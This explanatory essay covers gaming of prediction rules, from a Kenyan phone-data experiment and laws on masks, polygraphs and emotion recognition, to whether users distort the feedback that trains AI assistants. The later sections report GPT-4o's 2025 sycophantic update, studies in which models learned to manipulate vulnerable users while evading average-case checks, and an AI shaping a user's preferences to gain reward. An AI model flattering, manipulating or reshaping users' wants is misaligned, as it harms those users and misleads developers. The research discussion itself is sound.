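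In some weeks the app set no challenge, which showed how people normally behaved. In others it paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, at a randomly chosen rate. For example, one challenge paid 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The manipulation cost was estimated from how much people changed their behaviour for a given payment. In the linear model, the change in a signal equals the payment divided by this cost, so an estimated cost of 0.48 means that paying one cent per call produces about two extra calls a week.

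The table combines estimates from *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) and its online appendix. The last column follows from the costs.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Extra per week if each earns one cent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
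| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls made that nobody answered | 1.91 | 0.5 |
| Different people who sent a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were the easiest to fake, and received texts were almost as easy to fake as sent ones, presumably because a friend will reply. Complicated features, such as how much someone's texting varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. The average length of a call hardly changed, and the estimated cost of changing it is over 3 million. Figures this large shouldn't be taken literally, since the estimation method was designed to push uncertain costs upwards. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

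### Paid to look like someone else

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered people money to resemble a certain type of person. One challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone the app classified as a high earner. Others rewarded traits such as seeming intelligent or good with technology. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a standard rule or a strategy-robust one, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. People who saw the rule got the formula in plain language and sliders that showed how much they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts.

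For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The strategy-robust rule kept most of the reward for calls, cut the penalty for sent texts to 0.11 cents, and dropped the reward for texts received. It also introduced a penalty of 0.12 cents for evening texts, which are a little harder to fake.

Across all the challenges, 75 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when people saw the formula, compared with 39 percent when they didn't. Without the formula, people trying to pass as high earners seem to have made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the standard rule rewarded, though these changes could be due to chance.

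The next table shows the typical error for all challenges combined. The error is the gap between what the app paid someone and what it would have paid if it had known the truth about them.

| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Paid to look different, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Paid to look different, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

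Disclosure cut the performance of standard rules by 23 percent. Switching to a strategy-robust rule at the same time reduced the loss to 9.3 percent. Both losses are measured against the standard rule kept secret. The 2023 version of the paper gave these losses as 17 and 6 percent. Compared with its own performance under secrecy, the strategy-robust rule lost about 11 percent. The estimates are imprecise, with margins of error of roughly 11 to 35 percent for the standard rules and 1 to 18 percent for the robust ones.

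This is still the best evidence that strategy-robust rules work on real people. The researchers measured the costs in one part of the experiment and tested the rules in another. When the rules were disclosed, the robust rules had 11 percent less error, a difference that chance would rarely produce. For income alone, the difference was 5 percent and could easily be chance. When the rules were secret, the advantage was about 2 percent and also uncertain, so an operator who can keep its rules secret has much less reason to make them robust.

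The average may make the method look better than it is, though. According to the appendix, the researchers preferred challenges for which the two methods gave clearly different rules, and they acknowledge that this favours traits whose rules are sensitive to manipulation. The phone data also explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income and intelligence to begin with. The experiment lasted only a few months. A swindler with 30 SIM cards might find ways to produce texts or calls that cost far less than the researchers estimated, and a cut in the price of calls would change the costs for everyone.

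Few operators will want to pay more than a thousand people to distort their behaviour before launching a product. Björkegren and colleagues tested a cheaper method by asking 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The correlation between the guessed and measured costs was only 0.30. Even so, rules based on the guesses did substantially better than standard ones in a simulation for income, and about the same for intelligence. (One respondent pointed out that if the pay per second exceeded the price of a call, he would ring a friend and they would leave the line open all day.)

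### Signals that are harder to fake

An operator could drop the signals that people can fake. This requires guessing which signals are safe, but not estimating how hard each one is to fake, and it can be combined with secrecy and retraining. The complex trial protocol for brain-based lie detection uses a similar idea in its test design, and FICO 8 discounts a suspect signal rather than dropping it.

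Dropping easily faked signals can make predictions worse, because some of those signals are informative. In the Kenyan data, average battery level was among the best predictors and also among the easiest to manipulate. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated dropping the most manipulable signals, the rules became harder to game but in some cases predicted less well. In the most extreme case, no remaining signal was worth using. A strategy-robust rule can instead keep an easily faked signal at a lower weight.

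Signals that people can't change can also fail to register improvement. A lender that judged borrowers by where they grew up would be nearly impossible to game, but a borrower who had learned to manage money could not show it. Signals that are hard to fake also tend to be more intrusive. Someone can easily send a few extra texts, but she would have to rearrange her life to change a record of everywhere she goes.

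### Who pays for accuracy

A robust rule can be expensive for the people it classifies. If the school that admits children by the number of books at home sets its bar at 69, it admits exactly the families that started with at least 50. But when each book costs 0.1 and a place is worth 2, a family that started with 50 has to spend 1.9 to get a place it already deserved.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden as the least that deserving people would have to spend, on average, for the operator to accept them. If the deserving families are spread evenly between 50 and 89 books, the burden is 0.475, or almost a quarter of what a place is worth. Lowering the bar to 50 would reduce the burden to zero but let in undeserving families.

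Milli and colleagues prove that this conflict is general if looking more qualified always takes more effort and looking less qualified takes none. An operator who ignores gaming accepts anyone who appears more likely than not to qualify. Any stricter rule that is more accurate also increases the social burden, and of the rules worth considering, the most accurate one imposes the largest burden. They suggest that operators will often do better to choose a rule between these two. A private lender has little reason to do so, since it benefits from the accuracy while its honest customers bear the burden.

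*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies how the burden falls unequally on two groups that face the same published rule but different costs. Suppose a school requires families to have 79 books, and richer families know where to buy them at half price. For richer families, a place is worth buying up to 39 books, but for poorer families it is worth buying only 19. The school therefore admits richer families who started with as few as 40 books and turns away poorer ones who started with 59. Lowering the bar would admit more undeserving richer families, while raising it would exclude more deserving poorer ones.

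Hu and colleagues prove that in their model the operator's best rule always produces both false positives and false negatives. This holds even when the operator knows exactly how hard it is for each group to game the system, because it must apply the same threshold to every group.

One remedy is to subsidise the poorer group. If everybody could buy books at half price, a bar of 89 would sort all the families correctly. But a family that started with 80 books, and previously had to buy none, would now have to buy nine. Some poorer families gain a place in this example, but Hu and colleagues find other cases in which the subsidy leaves both groups worse off and only the operator gains. In many of those cases, everyone would have preferred that nobody could manipulate the system.

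If some families read the books they buy, part of the burden is an investment, and a subsidy looks much better. Both papers also assume that people respond perfectly to the rule, but the phone users in Kenya didn't.

### Laws against evasion and laws against inference

A law can reduce distortion by punishing evasion, which makes changing a signal riskier, or by forbidding operators to make an inference or act on it, which removes the reward for changing the signal. Either should bring behaviour closer to what is natural, but punishing evasion protects the operator's accuracy, while restricting inference protects people from the operator.

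Mask bans punish evasion, although most have little to do with software. France has banned face coverings in public places since 2011, with fines of up to €150, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2014. A similar Swiss law took effect in January 2025, with fines of up to 1,000 francs. Hong Kong introduced a ban during its 2019 protests. In England and Wales, police can order people in designated areas to remove items that hide their identity.

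Mask rules in the United States vary by state and locality. New York State repealed its 1845 mask ban in 2020, during the pandemic. In 2024 Nassau County, on Long Island, passed its own ban, with penalties of up to a year in jail and exemptions for health and religion. North Carolina tightened its law the same year.

Mask bans often include health exemptions, but the surgical masks they allow leave the eyes uncovered and so do little against face recognition. A strict ban therefore leaves people with only the least protective disguises. It applies both to people hiding from a warrant and to those who just don't want a shop to record their visit.

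In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from giving lie detector tests to staff or applicants. It exempts the government, which has prosecuted people for helping applicants beat its tests. Chad Dixon, who sold such training in Indiana, received eight months in prison in 2013 for wire fraud and obstruction. Doug Williams, a former police officer in Oklahoma, received two years in 2015 for mail fraud and witness tampering.

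Neither case made it a crime to explain how countermeasures work. Undercover agents told Williams they meant to lie in federal examinations, and he trained them anyway. Such prosecutions may deter coaches, who are useful because people seem to do badly with countermeasures they invent themselves. But prosecutions can't suppress the techniques, which researchers have published in journals for decades.

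Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as facial expressions or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants, so an employer may not use software to judge from a video interview whether a candidate is nervous.

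Under the guidelines, the ban doesn't cover emotions inferred from the content of written text, which isn't biometric data. A vendor might also argue that a score for politeness or trustworthiness measures personality rather than emotion, even if the software calculates it from facial movements. Outside work and education, the Act generally regulates emotion recognition instead of banning it, and it classifies polygraphs used by police and border authorities as high-risk.

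Banning an inference removes people's reason to distort the signal it relies on, provided they believe the ban works. Secrecy and strategy-robust rules don't have this advantage. But a job applicant can't see what the software does with her video. If she suspects that it still analyzes her face, she will keep smiling at the camera, even when the employer obeys the law.

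## Whether better inference degrades the signals used to align AI

As AI assistants get better at reading people, people may perform for them, as job applicants do when they smile at a camera for hiring software they don't trust. Developers would then train the next system on that performance. An applicant's performance distorts an employer's picture of one person, but this distortion could affect everyone who talks to an assistant, because developers use people's behaviour to decide how it will treat them all.

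### How assistants learn from people

A language model first learns to predict text, and further training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this further training for ChatGPT. The company trains the model on ideal answers written by people or other models. Then the model writes its own answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

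Some rewards come from paid raters, who read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula turns two scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. A lead of one point raises it to about 73 percent and a lead of three points to 95 percent. The assistant then learns to write answers that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

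Ordinary users also give feedback, by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by choosing between two answers side by side. Their conversations contain feedback too, such as the reply "shorter, please", although *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) finds that such remarks make a noisy training signal.

### The argument

The case that better inference will spoil these signals has five premises:

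1. Developers rely on people's behaviour to teach AI systems what people want.
2. As systems infer more from each act, each act has larger consequences for the person.
3. People notice this and change what they say and how they rate.
4. They change by different amounts, so developers can't simply subtract the change.
5. No undistorted signal can replace the one that developers lose.

The conclusion depends on all five. There is good evidence for some and almost none for others, and no published study seems to have tested the whole chain.

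### How much depends on behaviour

OpenAI's rewards consider whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules, and whether users like it. A computer can check a sum or run a program, so part of the training doesn't depend on people being candid. Developers need human behaviour mostly for questions whose answers can't be checked this way, such as how bluntly an assistant should criticise a user's bad poem.

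User behaviour also influences which models the public gets. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. In April 2025 it released an update largely because those users liked it, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Developers rely on behaviour for a limited but important part of what an assistant learns.

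### What a single act can do

Better inference doesn't always make a user's action matter more. One thumbs-down among millions barely changes the next model, however much the software infers from it. And a system that already has an accurate model of a user has less to learn from one more click.

Assistants with memory keep notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) shows ChatGPT saving the note "User prefers work-life balance" after someone mentioned this without asking it to remember. A passing remark could therefore affect career advice long afterwards.

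What an assistant knows about someone can also make its answers worse. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim that calls for correction or doubt. Putting a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points. The users and messages were synthetic, so the result doesn't show how often real people get bad answers. But it gives people who want an honest opinion a reason not to reveal their own.

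The stakes have therefore risen much more for what people tell their own assistant than for ratings that a developer pools with everyone else's.

### Do people change what they say?

Some ChatGPT users change how they ask questions to avoid sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, all from the second half of 2025, to find discussion of this behavior. One user used to ask whether bananas cause allergies while mentioning that he felt ill after eating one. He now asks about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, so that ChatGPT can't tell which answer he expects. Others test ChatGPT by pretending to be someone else.

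If the argument is right, we should expect this behaviour. The user hides information because the assistant would act on it, and anyone who later reads the conversation learns less about what worried him. By a rough keyword count, about 8 percent of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions for reducing flattery. This figure is weak evidence about users in general, because the researchers had searched for posts about flattery.

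People also use feedback to influence chatbots. The study of feedback in dialogues found users who praised a chatbot to encourage it to do something harmful. A reward model trained on that praise as if it were sincere would learn that people liked the answer.

Interviews suggest similar habits. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory. Some chose carefully what to disclose, disguised details in what they typed, or refused to use the feature. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) reports that some people with AI companions deleted conversations to shape what the companion "knew" about them.

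Yet the same companion users often shared more because the AI remembered them, and several worried more about the company losing their data than about it having too much. A student in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) described telling ChatGPT about insecurities that would be hard to tell a close friend.

The closest thing to a direct test suggests the same. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that had access to their earlier conversations, one that had a summary of a long personal questionnaire they had filled in, or one that had no information about them.

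Participants in the first two groups rated the chatbot as more personalised, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations, but didn't report disclosing any less than the third group did. When the researchers counted disclosures in the conversations, the memory group averaged 3.34 and the group without personalisation 3.04. That difference could only just be due to chance, but it would support the argument only if the memory group had disclosed less.

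The trial is a limited test of the argument. Participants were paid to discuss set topics and knew that researchers were collecting the conversations, so even the group without personalisation may have been guarded. A remembered quarrel with a sister also had no consequences outside the study. Still, the trial was large and randomised, and participants noticed that a system knew more about them and did not go quiet.

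It measured what people said, not how they rated answers for training. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people rate answers differently because they think an assistant is profiling them.

### The users who don't notice

Many people don't know enough about what the assistant does to adapt sensibly. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed thought its memory lasted for only one chat, while others thought everything they typed became training data. Even an AI researcher among the interviewees had never used the memory feature. According to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82 percent of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive, but research indicates that most users don't understand providers' policies. *What should AI forget?* (2026) adds that users often misunderstand what deleting their data does.

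Even a clear notice may change little if people don't read it. The best evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything. In one experiment, participants could agree to let their choices train an AI and could also read how it would use them. Most agreed and most didn't read. Those who agreed without reading played much like people who hadn't heard about the training, while those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers. (Readers may have been fairer-minded to begin with.)

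Users' ignorance of what an assistant infers protects the signal only while it lasts, and some users may find out before others. If half of the users find out, their ratings may become harder to interpret than when nobody knew, as with a scoring rule that only some people know.

### When steering makes a signal clearer

The ultimatum game also shows why adaptation might help. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five earlier studies with the game, in which people who knew they were training an AI changed their choices to teach it fairness, and the change persisted afterwards. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a report from the researchers' university, WashU.

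Treiman and colleagues conclude that developers can't assume human training data are unbiased. That is right if developers want to predict how people play when no AI is learning from them. But if they want to know how people think an AI should treat others, the choices people change because they are training an AI may be better evidence. Unlike a tired player who accepts two dollars, a participant who rejects an unfair offer in order to make a point has thought about the system she is helping to build.

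The same goes for a ChatGPT user who tells the assistant to challenge faulty reasoning. A developer would learn more about what the user wants from that instruction than from a week of absent-minded thumbs-ups. In these cases people are steering the system towards what they want, and the developer loses information only if she mistakes the steering for a spontaneous reaction.

Hiding is more damaging. If a man avoids mentioning his debts because he fears what an assistant will infer, the assistant learns nothing about what help he would like with them. People can also steer a system toward aims that its developer shouldn't adopt. Treiman told WashU that the participants' apparent wish for fairness was encouraging, but that "other people might have different agendas".

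The motive also affects whether better inference would make the problem worse. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) distinguishes an intuitive response, driven by social norms, from a deliberate attempt to gain something. Better inference may not change people's behaviour any further if they behave well out of habit whenever they know that a machine is learning, but it probably will if they calculate what they stand to gain.

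### Different people, different distortions

A developer could correct for a distortion that was the same for everyone, but the little evidence available suggests that it varies from person to person. In the music experiment, Cen and colleagues found that some kinds of people adapted more than others, though even older participants, whom one might expect to be naive, adapted. Some of the Reddit users hid the answer they hoped for, while others, often lonely or distressed, wanted the assistant to affirm them. The interviews in China suggest that people differ partly because they have different beliefs about how memory works. Someone who thinks that memory ends with the chat opens a new window, while someone who thinks it feeds the training data worries about typing anything private.

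How much information a reward model would lose from this is unknown. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a rough idea of its tolerance. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a growing share of a public set of comparisons, then measured the average gap between the scores that the trained reward model gave to preferred and rejected answers. The gap halved when Wu swapped about 16 percent of the pairs for a small model and 33 percent for a larger one.

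Developers might not notice damage that occurs well before that point. Swapping 10 percent of the pairs lowered the small model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by less than one percentage point. Wu nearly destroyed the signal by swapping the 30 percent of pairs in which the two answers were closest, but swapping the 30 percent with the clearest winner left it largely intact.

Real adaptation would probably be concentrated in subjects where people feel exposed, such as health, money and politics, rather than spread at random. An assistant could then look well trained on average even though its developer knew much less about what people want from it on those subjects.

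### Raters with an agenda

Paid raters have little reason to hide, because they are usually judging answers to someone else's question and their choices don't affect the advice they get at home. But they may care how the finished assistant behaves, and *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what could happen if they let that influence their ratings.

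The model has k raters, each of whom gives her own weight to every feature of an answer. The developer wants the assistant that benefits the raters most on average. A rater may report her preferences honestly or as if her weights were different. A training method is *strategyproof* if no rater can get an assistant she likes better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Suppose five raters care only about jokes. Two like them, each with a weight of 1, and three dislike them, each with a weight of −1. The average is −0.2, so the assistant avoids jokes. Now one of the two who like jokes answers as if her weight were 3. Under the comparison formula, she picks the funnier of two otherwise equal answers 95 percent of the time instead of 73 percent. The average rises to 0.2, so the assistant jokes with everybody.

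Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two recent training methods for raters with differing preferences can be manipulated in this way. With one of them, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad. But any method that fully prevents such manipulation (a "strategyproof" method) will, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, where k is the number of raters, or 1 percent with 100 raters.

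The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem about voting. A voting rule that never rewards lying must either always follow one voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter may disagree with everyone else, and the two options may be bad for everyone. Raters who mostly agree would do much better than this worst case.

To avoid most of the cost, the paper proposes a method that is only approximately strategyproof:

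1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from her own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median across raters instead of the average, which gives a range of plausible medians.
4. Choose the assistant that does best if the least favourable of those medians is the true one.

In the example, the median weight on jokes is −1 whether the enthusiast reports 1 or 3, so exaggerating gains her nothing. With real data, the estimates are uncertain, which leaves her a small incentive to lie. The upper limit on what she can gain halves if each rater judges four times as many comparisons, provided the comparisons cover all kinds of answers well. As the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, the assistant approaches the best one.

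The method escapes the 1/k limit because it assumes that a developer can produce any combination of features. That is doubtful for some features, since an answer can't easily be both as short and as thorough as possible. The paper also assumes that raters misreport, without observing it, and that they care about the finished assistant rather than what the operator infers about them. The median limits the influence of a few people who exaggerate, but it can't recover the views of a majority who are too cautious to give them.

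### Seeing through the distortion

A system that reads people better might also be better at recognising when they are putting on an act. An assistant with months of conversations could connect a neutral question about bananas with an earlier complaint about a rash. Developers can also estimate how reliable each person's ratings are. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes doing this by showing users one answer from a strong model and one from a weaker model, and looking at which they choose. This suits anonymous users, who can't be given contracts or tests, but it could also treat people with unusual tastes as unreliable.

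Correction is harder here than in lending, because a lender eventually learns who repaid, but a developer never finds out for certain what a user really wanted. The user's satisfaction months later is the nearest equivalent, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company is revising its feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. But users also report their long-term satisfaction themselves, so they can distort it too.

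Another option is to have AI models do the judging, since they have no privacy to protect. Wu tested 15 models by calmly telling each that it had preferred the answer it had just rejected. Nine almost never accepted this false claim. But when Wu explicitly pressed models to abandon a choice they had actually made, the typical model gave in 91 percent of the time. AI judges can also introduce their own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against AI judges whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down.

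Neither finding shows that AI judges are useless, and paid raters and checkable tasks are still available, so these might replace a spoiled signal. They are weakest as substitutes for signals about what a particular person wants from her own assistant, because a paid rater or an AI judge can only guess at that.

### Bad signals without any hiding

Alignment signals can also go wrong when nobody is adapting to inference, for example through ordinary error by raters. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to detect 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and many praised the answer they had rejected. Some may have noticed without objecting, and a choice that someone later forgets could still have been sincere. But the result suggests that many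 comparisons reflect only a weak preference.

Inconsistent raters can also change the majority's answer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from data on whether content was harmful, which flipped the result for 18.6 percent of prompts. Some of these raters may have had no settled opinion, rather than one they were hiding.

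A model can also learn to please people instead of helping them. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The company's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The users who clicked thumbs-up may have been sincere, because people often do like an answer that takes their side. Their clicks accurately reflected how they felt at that moment but were a poor guide to what was good for them.

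Human raters favour agreement less than this episode might suggest. In the three sets of human comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, the preferred answer was usually as agreeable as the rejected one. It was more agreeable more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The agreement was often appropriate. But on mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to the website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points.

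A model trained on user feedback can also learn to target particular users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A developer who checked the average conversation would probably have missed the manipulation.

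A system may also change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a man called Bob who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If an AI shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The AI loses 100 points for the first one, which Bob dislikes, and gains 100 for each one after that. Over three or more steps, an AI that maximises Bob's reactions as they happen will therefore always convert him.

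Bob's later ratings are honest and the AI interprets them correctly, but the AI created the preference it is satisfying. Using his original preferences instead would protect Bob in this case, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would lock in those views. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change, and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that it would have the AI do nothing in many situations.

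One of these causes can lead to another. The Reddit users began hiding the answer they hoped for because the assistant had learned to please them. A developer who sees only that ratings have become less informative can't tell whether people are hiding, guessing, enjoying flattery or changing their minds.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The music-player study by Cen and colleagues offers a starting point, because the player treated everyone alike and only the explanations differed. In a similar experiment with an assistant, everyone would first compare the same 60 pairs of answers, before hearing anything about profiles. Some pairs would concern health, money or politics, and some would appear twice. Participants would then use an assistant for a month in one of four randomly assigned groups:

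- *Pooled*: the researchers will combine ratings anonymously, and nobody will get a personalised assistant.
- *Taste profile*: after the month, the assistant will use each person's ratings to learn which kinds of answers she likes.
- *Full profile*: the assistant will also infer traits such as income, health and politics from her ratings and conversations, and will use them in its answers.
- *Updated model*: people hear the same explanation as the pooled group, but the researchers keep retraining the assistant on the group's ratings.

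The first three groups would use one model that never changes. At the end, the researchers would keep their promises, and everyone would then compare the 60 pairs again. At both sessions, people would also make some private choices between kinds of answers on their own devices, which would send the researchers only group totals.

| Cause | What the results would show |
|---|---|
| Adaptation to inference | Ratings in the full-profile group move away from those in the other unchanging-model groups, while private choices stay alike |
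| Raters' errors | People contradict themselves on repeated pairs about equally often in every group |
| A model that learns to please | The updated model gets better ratings than the unchanging one, but outside experts find its answers less accurate |
| A system that changes what people want | By the end, private choices in the updated-model group differ from those in the pooled group |

The comparison between the two profile groups matters most. Both have a reason to steer their future assistant, but only the full-profile group has to worry about what else the assistant will infer. The argument is about how much people expect an AI to infer. The ultimatum-game studies instead varied whether an AI would learn from people at all, and Akbulut and colleagues varied what the chatbot knew.

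The researchers could also check whether a developer could subtract the change, by calculating how far each person's ratings shifted between the two sessions. The shifts would vary even in the pooled group, because people are inconsistent. If they varied no more in the full-profile group, subtracting the average shift would recover most of the signal. If they varied much more, especially on health, money and politics, the ratings would have lost information in the way predicted.

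The experiment's weak point is the private choices, because people who distrust the assistant may not believe that their devices send only totals. Paid volunteers may also have less to hide than people who already consult an assistant about their marriages and debts. A developer could run the experiment on its own users, but a test of whether they trust the developer would then depend on their trusting what it says it records.
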